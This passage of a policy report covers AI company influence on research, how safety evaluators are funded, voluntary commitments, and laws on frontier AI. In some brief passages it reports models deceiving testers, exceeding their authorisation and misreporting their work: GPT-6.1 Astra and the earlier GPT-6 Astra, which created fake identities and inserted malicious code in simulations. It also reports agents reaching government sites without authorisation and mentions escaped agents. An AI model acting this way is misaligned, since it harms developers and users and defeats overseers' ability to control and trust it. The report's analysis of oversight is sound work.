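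University research mostly has the same gaps as the companies' research. Company priorities may have spread to academics, or these subjects may be impossible to study well without records of how people use the products, which only the companies have. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, the lack of data and a preoccupation with existential risk that they think has also reached universities. Their study cannot separate these causes because it does not record which university papers had company funding. It also leaves out system cards, where companies report many of their tests, so it may understate the companies' work on misuse and persuasion.

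A better test of bias would follow similar academics with and without company grants and check whether their research topics diverged after the grants began. Neither study does this. There is good evidence that companies and universities study somewhat different things, but hardly any evidence on whether a company grant changes what a professor chooses to study.

### Who stays in universities

In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. University computer science departments hired at a fairly steady rate over the same period. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that companies are gaining control over the technology's future. According to Brookings' summary of the work, the companies' advantages are data, computing power and skilled people. Thompson told MIT Sloan that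 academics were getting priced out.

*Who is leading in AI?* (2023) adds, citing earlier studies, that companies carry out almost all of the training runs that use the most computing power, and that papers with a company author get about twice as many citations as others. Training costs have since risen further. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*.

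Hiring by AI companies weakens outside scrutiny even when the companies don't influence anyone's opinions. A new PhD who wants to study the largest models joins a company because it has the models and pays better. That leaves fewer people outside the companies who can check their claims, and those who remain may hope to join one later.

Students are still interested in safety research. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years. But safety work increasingly happens at companies and non-profits, which have more resources than universities and move faster. These figures don't show whether a researcher at Google reaches different conclusions from those she would have reached in Toronto.

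### What gets published, and who speaks up

Direct evidence, such as the leaked Google instructions, shows that companies restrict what their own staff publish. Strauss and colleagues also found that public research fell between 2023 and 2024, especially steeply at Google DeepMind, which fits Nicholas Carlini's reason for leaving. Outside researchers are restricted mainly by contracts that let a company approve or redact a report.

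The effect of company money on researchers' willingness to criticise is the hardest to measure, because a researcher who decides to keep quiet leaves no record. Abdalla and Abdalla note that the Vector Institute has said little about the ethical problems of its funders, but admit that the funding may not be the reason. METR's admission that it left some unflattering claims out of its Frontier Risk Report is better evidence. In a disclosure quoted by NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR also said that free model use and work on unreleased models gave it an incentive to stay on good terms.

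METR takes no company money, so the pressure on it came from needing access to models. A professor who has a company grant but doesn't need unreleased models might well feel freer to criticise the company than an evaluator who has no grant or contract but hopes to test its next model.

### The FrontierMath dispute

A dispute about a mathematics test shows that company funding can matter even when nobody has falsified anything. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems created by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored a little over 25% on it. Fortune (2025) reported that earlier models had scored less than 2%.

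Around the time of that announcement, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had supported the benchmark, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the answers. Those details became public in January 2025, after an Epoch contractor complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role. According to The Decoder's account of the complaint, most of them had believed that only Epoch would use their work.

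Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had the solutions to all except a planned "holdout" set of 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch had also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November 2024 but got permission only in time for the o3 announcement. OpenAI's contract therefore explains why the public did not know, but not why the mathematicians weren't told, because Epoch was always free to tell them that an AI company was paying. Had they known, some might have refused to help a company improve its models, or asked for more money.

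Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, disclosed in the discussion under *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* that OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. OpenAI also denied using them to guide o3's development. According to The Decoder, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed o3's reported score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set. Besiroglu had cited that set as a safeguard that allowed independent checks, but Epoch was still finishing it.

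A company can benefit from a test's answers without training on them, for instance by scoring several versions of a model and announcing the one that did best. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but people who read about the 25% score in December had no way of knowing that OpenAI could have.

Epoch apologised, contacted the existing contributors individually, and promised to disclose sponsors publicly and to tell future contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work. These changes dealt with the secrecy, and the holdout set removed part of OpenAI's advantage, but OpenAI still owned the problems and commissioned a harder set. Epoch had approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, so the alternative to a company-funded benchmark may have been a smaller one or none.

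### Who pays the evaluators

METR has gone furthest in refusing company money, and it can now afford to. It received commitments of around $71 million over six months of 2026, up from total contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC (*AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). METR told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people at the trading firm Jane Street and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office.

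METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, and its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its new funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barnes used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind.

Critics have objected more to METR's personal ties than to its finances. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, attacked METR's links with people and investors connected to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. Under its conflict of interest policy, it weighs possible bias against the skills a project requires.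 Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have had contact with the companies. He is surely right for now, because the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide.

Apollo Research, by contrast, says in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks the organisations it assesses to pay a fair market price, as companies do in more established industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it accepts no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also bars staff from working on companies in which they have a financial interest, and turns down jobs that would misrepresent its research.

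These rules would stop a company from paying for a good result, but not from hiring someone else next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry of an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Apollo Research's investors presumably want its business to grow. As a safeguard, the company reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of its funders and may put its mission first. It gave the seat to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and a prominent critic of AI companies.

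According to NPR, neither Anthropic's nor Accenture's press release addressed the possible conflict between Accenture's paid evaluation work and its other business with Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund evaluators and said the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool.

Companies can pressure evaluators whether or not they pay them. Kokotajlo told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed what had happened, which was more useful to readers than a silent compromise or a refusal.

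In many cases, OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 also let it approve each member of the evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, as the article discloses. A company has security reasons to vet people who will see its secrets. But a researcher who hopes to join such a team may hesitate to criticise OpenAI in public.

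### Other ways to pay

| Who pays | Who could cut off an evaluator | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The assessed company | The company | The evaluator wants the next contract |
| Donors | The donors | Gifts are unpredictable, and donors have their own views on AI |
| A voluntary pool of companies | The fund's managers | A large contributor can threaten to leave |
| A compulsory levy on companies | A public body | It needs a law |
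| Taxpayers | The government | Politicians can cut the budget or suppress results |

Donors have paid most of the cost of independent work so far. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, offered $200,000 to $5 million per project for work on evaluating AI capabilities. In October 2025, a coalition of foundations committed $500 million over five years, according to Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI*, though not only for testing models.

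An article in Tech Policy Press argues that donations are too small and uncertain to support the whole field. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would start with money from its founding members. An evaluator would no longer depend on one customer. But the forum's members are the companies that need evaluating, and they might all prefer evaluators who cause little trouble. Separate managers with fixed terms and contributions promised several years ahead would help.

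A levy would solve the problem of companies leaving the pool or never joining it. It need not be large, since 0.1% of $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, a little less than METR raised in its record six months. Public money avoids any link between a company's contribution and its evaluator, but the government can threaten the evaluator's independence instead, as it did when officials told the American testing centre to stop publishing.

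Who chooses the evaluator probably matters more than who pays. A company that pays into a neutral fund but still chooses among evaluators can pick the mildest, and the evaluators will know this when they write their reports. If an outside body assigns the evaluator, the evaluator can write an unfavourable report without losing its next job, even if the company pays. The assigning body would have to match skills to the task, since a specialist in viruses cannot check how a company monitors its coding agents. With so few qualified organisations, it would often have only one or two candidates.

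Licensing evaluators is a partial substitute. Fathom, a policy non-profit, wants governments to license independent verification organisations. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on AI companies for revenue could start "rubber-stamping stuff". The risk of losing a licence gives an evaluator a reason to avoid careless work. But a company could still shop around among licensed evaluators unless someone else chose one for it.

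Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough for academics. They favour cutting or severely limiting financial ties, as public health researchers did with tobacco. If this were applied strictly today, many AI researchers would lose their access to models as well as their grants, so Abdalla and Abdalla also want laws that make companies open their systems to academics with no ties to them. Strauss and colleagues propose a version of this for data on how people use AI products. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. A researcher with that kind of access could study how a chatbot affects its users without relying on the company's goodwill.

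## Whether companies keep voluntary commitments

As long as no law guarantees researchers access to AI models, they depend on companies' promises, which companies can break or rewrite. Outsiders have tried to track how well companies keep their promises since 2023, when leading American companies made their first major set of commitments to a government.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

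Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test their models for dangers, with outside help, to share information about risks, to protect the weights of unreleased models and to reward people who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated images and sound, report what their models can do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

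Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies against the eight commitments, which they divided into 30 yes-or-no items using the original wording. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three items: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on staff access. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every item, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

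The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it reports for each company.)

These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guards its model weights well but tells nobody gets the same zero as one that leaves them unprotected. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company could also get a point it hardly deserved. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection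 of child abuse material.

Companies could get some points with little or no effort. Half of them made no models that produce images or sound, so they got full marks for labelling such output. Without those points, the average falls to about 50%. All 16 also got a point for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to a consortium run by the American testing centre, whether or not they had shared anything there.

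The study can't show how much the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies do that anyway to sell their models. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average and the next eight 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' ordinary business was already closer to what the White House wanted. The commitments are more likely to have influenced the sharing of non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for that, based on testing agreements they signed a year after making the commitments.

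Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suit each company's business, and include a way for the public to check them, such as a report after six months. The 2023 commitments included no such check, so a team of academics had to search through hundreds of company documents to find out what the companies had done.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on their safety practices twice a year. For the latest edition, published in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Their evidence included material that Wang and colleagues excluded, such as lawsuits, incidents and answers to a private survey, which five of the companies completed.

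| Company | Disclosed compliance with the 2023 commitments | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | C- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | – | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | D- | D- | D- | F |
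| xAI | – | F | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | – | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | – | F | F | F | F |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI systems that could threaten humanity's survival. The five companies with a dash did not make the 2023 commitments.

Small differences in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The experts chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The institute is also a campaigning organisation. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and whether the company answered the institute's survey. A company that disagrees with the institute about policy may therefore lose marks without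 having broken any promise. This could perhaps explain a gap as small as C to C+, but it could hardly explain one as large as C+ to F.

The experts found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had created a durable replacement.

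By the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed support for a different kind of pause. It would start only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop at the same time on terms that others could verify. According to the institute, the proposals did not specify what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Such a promise is hard to break because its conditions may never be met.

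### A fifth of the computing power

OpenAI made a much more precise promise in July 2023, the same month it signed the White House commitments. It set up a team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Jan Leike co-led this team until he resigned ten months later, complaining that it had been "struggling for compute". OpenAI shut the team down the same week. Because the promise set a total for four years, OpenAI might have argued until then that most of the computing power was still to come, but that argument was no longer plausible once the team had been closed.

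Outsiders had almost no part in this. OpenAI announced the pledge itself, and nobody outside the company could see how it divided its computing power between teams. The public learned of the problem from an employee who left. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their concern about safety who had recently left the company, including the team's two leaders. The publicity about the broken promise hurt OpenAI but did not bring the team back. An outside auditor with quarterly figures on computing power could have reported the shortage while the team still existed.

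### A model held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI shelves release of new AI model that can evade human oversight*.

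The decision was costly. It came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company likes to show new products. Jackson (2026) noted in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that some users were promising to switch to Anthropic's models. OpenAI kept part of its investment, because it planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did. But a company that cared only about sales would probably have launched the model with a warning and fixed it later.

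According to the published accounts, OpenAI's own tests found the problem, and none mentions an outside evaluator who found it or asked for the delay. Outsiders may still have made it harder to launch the model, because a launch that went wrong that week would have been unusually embarrassing. On the same day, Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulations, that model had created fake identities to deceive software developers and inserted malicious code into public projects. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. OpenAI's president was also due at the White House the next day to discuss AI safety.

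Jackson thought OpenAI had made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it, because the next company might decide differently. OpenAI has not published a numerical standard for staying within authorisation that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company kept a promise or used its discretion well, or predict what it will do with a slightly better-behaved and much more profitable model.

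### When a promise is worth keeping

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why a company might keep one promise and break another. Suppose a promise brings the company goodwill worth *r*, for example from customers, recruits and politicians. Keeping the promise costs *d*. Breaking it costs *s* if somebody notices, which happens with probability *q*, so the expected cost is *q* × *s*.

After signing, the company compares the two costs and keeps the promise if *qs* is at least *d*. It anticipates this choice before signing, so it signs only if *r* is greater than the smaller of *d* and *qs*. In the table, keeping the promise always costs 3 and being caught always costs 10.

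| Goodwill (*r*) | Chance that somebody notices (*q*) | Expected cost of breaking the promise (*qs*) | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | Signs and breaks the promise, gaining 2 − 1 = 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | Does not sign, because it would keep the promise and lose 3 − 2 = 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | Signs and keeps the promise, gaining 4 − 3 = 1 |

Better monitoring alone moves the company from the first row to the second, where it makes no promise instead of breaking one. For a company to make a promise and keep it, outsiders need to catch violations often enough and make the goodwill worth more than what the company gives up by complying. METR faced this trade-off when it let companies withdraw silently from its pilot assessment, which made both joining and leaving safer for them.

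A government may have good reason to accept a vague commitment first and add checks later. If a company signs while *q* is 0.1 and monitoring then improves, it already has the goodwill, and keeping the promise at a loss of 3 becomes better than breaking it at an expected loss of 5. This works less well the second time, because companies will expect it.

A real company can also revise its promise publicly. If announcing a retreat means a loss of 2 in goodwill, the company will prefer that to a loss of 3 from keeping the promise or an expected loss of 5 from breaking it and risking being caught. Four leading companies publicly retreated from their promises to pause. They drew some criticism and a worse grade, but avoided the larger embarrassment of being caught.

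The model leaves out a lot. Nobody can measure *r* or *s*, and people within a company don't all act on the same calculation. Some managers may keep a promise at a loss because they think it is right, and a sales team may break one without the chief executive knowing. The cost of keeping a promise is also fixed in the model, but in practice it depends heavily on what competitors do.

### Amodei's Race to the Top

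Amodei believes that one careful company can change these incentives for the others, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top" (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei, 2026). Many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which one it was. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

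In the illustration, this raises *r*, because a company that adopts the practice can hire people it would otherwise lose. If the gain is large enough, the company moves from the second row to the third.

Some of the evidence is consistent with the idea that competition encourages companies to make and keep safety commitments. Leike's move to Anthropic meant that a broken promise directly helped a competitor with a better reputation for safety. Safety policies spread from Anthropic to eleven other companies, and when Amodei promised access for evaluators, Altman matched the promise within a day. But governments had asked for the policies, and public alarm about escaped agents was also putting pressure on both men to promise access. Amodei's evidence about recruits is his own recollection, and he refers to the practice only as "X", so nobody else can check which company changed what.

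The race also seems to work better for practices that are cheap and easy to see. A recruit can easily check whether a company has published a safety policy, but not whether it would give up six months of revenue to follow the policy, which the company itself may not know.

Military work is a harder test of whether companies follow each other's example. Anthropic was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. If the race to the top were strong, rivals should have felt pressure to set similar limits. But the Future of Life Institute found that the industry had moved towards military work between 2024 and 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic itself had gradually reversed earlier bans, and xAI and Mistral were also seeking defence partnerships. Part of that shift came before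 Anthropic's refusal, so it doesn't clearly show how rivals responded, but it gives little support to the idea that companies follow an example when it is expensive.

A leading company can also lower other companies' standards. Anthropic's rivals had less reason to promise a pause after Anthropic dropped its own promise in February 2026.

Amodei acknowledges that the race works best when the careful company is ahead, since others then have more reason to copy it, but that a careful company that stays ahead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy. But in the same essay he calls for laws that would require audits and limit the speed of development, so he evidently doesn't expect a good example to be enough.

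### Chemical plants and nuclear reactors

Other industries have tried to regulate themselves after a disaster. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which committed its members to codes of practice on pollution, safety and openness with local communities.

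King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked by comparing the toxic emissions of members and non-members from 1987 to 1996, taking account of differences such as size and type of production. They found no evidence that the programme had made its members improve faster, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The programme may not have caused this, because companies chose whether to join, and those that did may have differed in ways the data did not capture. But the result is what the first row of the illustration would lead one to expect, because members got the goodwill of belonging and the association did not punish those that did little.

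King and Lenox could do this study only because a 1986 law had forced factories to report their toxic emissions. Wang and colleagues had to rely on what AI companies chose to publish. A mandatory public record of incidents in which AI agents exceeded their authority would let researchers compare companies that signed a commitment with those that did not.

American nuclear operators had more success. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every company that runs a nuclear plant in the country joined. Teams that include engineers from other companies inspect and grade each plant, so an operator that falls short is quite likely to be caught. The institute keeps the grades from the public, but the operators' chief executives see how their plants compare, and a poor grade can raise a plant's insurance costs.

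The institute also had the backing of a regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can fine an operator or close its plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how much this backing mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had pressed the plant's owner for years to improve the management, with little result. In 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner a damning assessment, which helped force out the company's top executives. The institute's inspectors had understood the problem well before the shutdown, but the owner took them much more seriously afterwards.

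Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer over the following decade. The institute's exact contribution to this decline is unknown, because the commission was tightening its rules at the same time.

Like nuclear operators, AI companies have a reason to care about one another's safety. An accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them, and the attack on Hugging Face brought similar pressure on AI companies that had nothing to do with it. But most American electricity companies had regional monopolies when they founded their institute, so a utility that closed a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to another utility. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, its customers could immediately switch to Anthropic.

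### Slowing down together

Competition would matter less if all the leading companies slowed down at once. Suppose in the illustration that a company loses only 1 by keeping its promise if its rivals make the same sacrifice, because customers have nowhere better to go. With goodwill of 2 and an even chance that somebody notices a violation, the company now signs and keeps its promise, whereas it refused to sign when it would have lost 3 by acting alone.

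American antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to delay their models. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. If three companies agreed to hold back their best models for six months, the public might be safer, but customers would get worse products because the companies had agreed not to compete. Joint safety standards can also create antitrust risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market.

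Companies also lack official guidance on which kinds of cooperation between competitors are legally safe. Federal agencies withdrew their guidelines in December 2024, asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026, and had not issued one by July.

In September, Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate. Constantin (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe had nobody to ask for one. According to Asianet Newsable's *Why Is OpenAI Pushing To ‘Pace’ AI Development*, OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal. But its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for the safety talks it had been holding with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

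OpenAI's question to Congress and Lehane's statement are compatible, because the talks seem to have been about working together on safety, which is much easier to defend in court than an agreement to delay products. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that Altman also argued companies could start without an exemption, for example by bringing in independent auditors. A company can always slow down by itself, but the law becomes a problem when the company wants a competitor to promise to do the same.

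*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. There is reason to be wary, since a loosely worded exemption could protect agreements that mainly keep out smaller competitors. But companies that agree to slow down together also face a real legal risk, and good intentions would be a weak defense in court.

Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract their data. By mid-September, Congress had added it to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. As described there, the exemption would let one company warn another that its agents had escaped, but would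 not clearly let the two agree to stop training such agents.

### The accord of September 2026

President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The White House now lists xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for all AI. The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

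Each company committed itself to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training and after release, and that stop them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

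The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard noted that the accord lets each company choose its auditor and does not specify how the auditor should run tests. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. Five days after the signing, Trump announced a federal task force on AI, but nothing released at that point gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*.

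At first, nobody could say when a company had failed to keep the accord, a weakness it shared with the 2023 commitments. Officials and the companies partly fixed this at a meeting on 3 December by agreeing on dates, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed the internal team, hired an outside auditor, and announced a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
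| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for its controls in place; the company will also "aim" to have its board committee meet and review compliance |

Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder for them to learn whether the auditor is any good or what it found, because the accord sends the auditor's reports to the company's own board. A company could meet every deadline by hiring a friendly firm and giving it little access, and outsiders would find this hard to notice.

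The accord is most likely to change the companies that have done the least so far. Anthropic and OpenAI already had outside evaluators when the White House set the deadlines, so hiring an auditor may take them little effort. In June, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If xAI has a working team and a competent auditor by the new year, the accord will probably deserve much of the credit. Nvidia's case is less clear because it is mainly a chipmaker, and Wang and colleagues had already criticised the 2023 commitments for applying the same terms to companies with very different businesses.

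The nuclear operators' institute drew much of its authority from a regulator that could close a plant. The accord gives officials no such power, though they can hurt a company in other ways. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. A company that angered the White House by ignoring the accord might fear the same treatment. But officials can also use such unrelated powers to punish a company for its politics, or choose not to use them against a friend. An auditor hired under the accord can't count on officials' support when it reports a serious problem and the company's board does nothing.

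## How voluntary practices become law

No regulator enforces the White House accord, but legislators have already made some similar practices compulsory. Usually, a company first tries a practice voluntarily, researchers describe it and compare versions, governments copy the description into guidance or a pledge, and a legislature then requires it. Safety policies went through these stages in a little over two years, from Anthropic's first policy to 1 January 2026, when California began to require them from large developers.

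Reports on individual models took longer. In 2019 *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, written by researchers mostly at Google, proposed that developers publish a short document on each model's intended uses and test results. Companies expanded these into the long system cards that now accompany model launches, and California also requires a report of this kind.

Attempts to turn voluntary practices into law sometimes fail. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans, which most leading developers already did. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts.

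### California and New York

California's legislature first passed SB 1047, which would have gone well beyond what companies were doing by requiring annual outside audits from 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, then asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Companies design their own precautions, because they have much of the expertise, and disclose the evidence for them, while the state checks their claims. SB 53, which became law in September 2025, takes this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since legislators who act too early may entrench bad ones.

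SB 53 covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

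SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework, so a voluntary promise becomes a legal duty. But the company still writes the promise, and can weaken it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic could therefore lawfully drop its promise to pause.

The law may even encourage vague promises, because a company that promises to stop training when a particular test gives a particular result can now be fined if it carries on, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" hardly can. The first public accusation under SB 53 involved wording of this kind. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework called for. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that it had complied. The group's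 founder, Tyler Johnston, described the law's requirements to Fortune (2026) as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against it. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought most of the text close to California's. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

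The Illinois law of July 2026 imposes similar duties and adds the annual audits that California had failed to enact. On the day the Illinois House passed the bill, OpenAI published a voluntary governance framework designed to fit all three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

### The European code

The European Union passed its law first and worked out the practices afterwards. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, but does not specify how. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics, to write a code of practice that would supply the details. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, led the group on technical safeguards. Marta Ziosi, who later co-wrote the Carnegie report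 on SB 53, was a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including companies, academics and campaign groups, commented on three drafts of the code between November 2024 and the spring of 2025. The first was little more than an outline, with many open questions. The second added detailed measures and indicators for judging whether a company had met them. The third cut much of that detail and left only four risks that every company had to assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It moved large-scale discrimination to a list of optional subjects. The final code, published in July 2025, again had companies consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for further dangers, but those four remained the only ones they must always assess in full.

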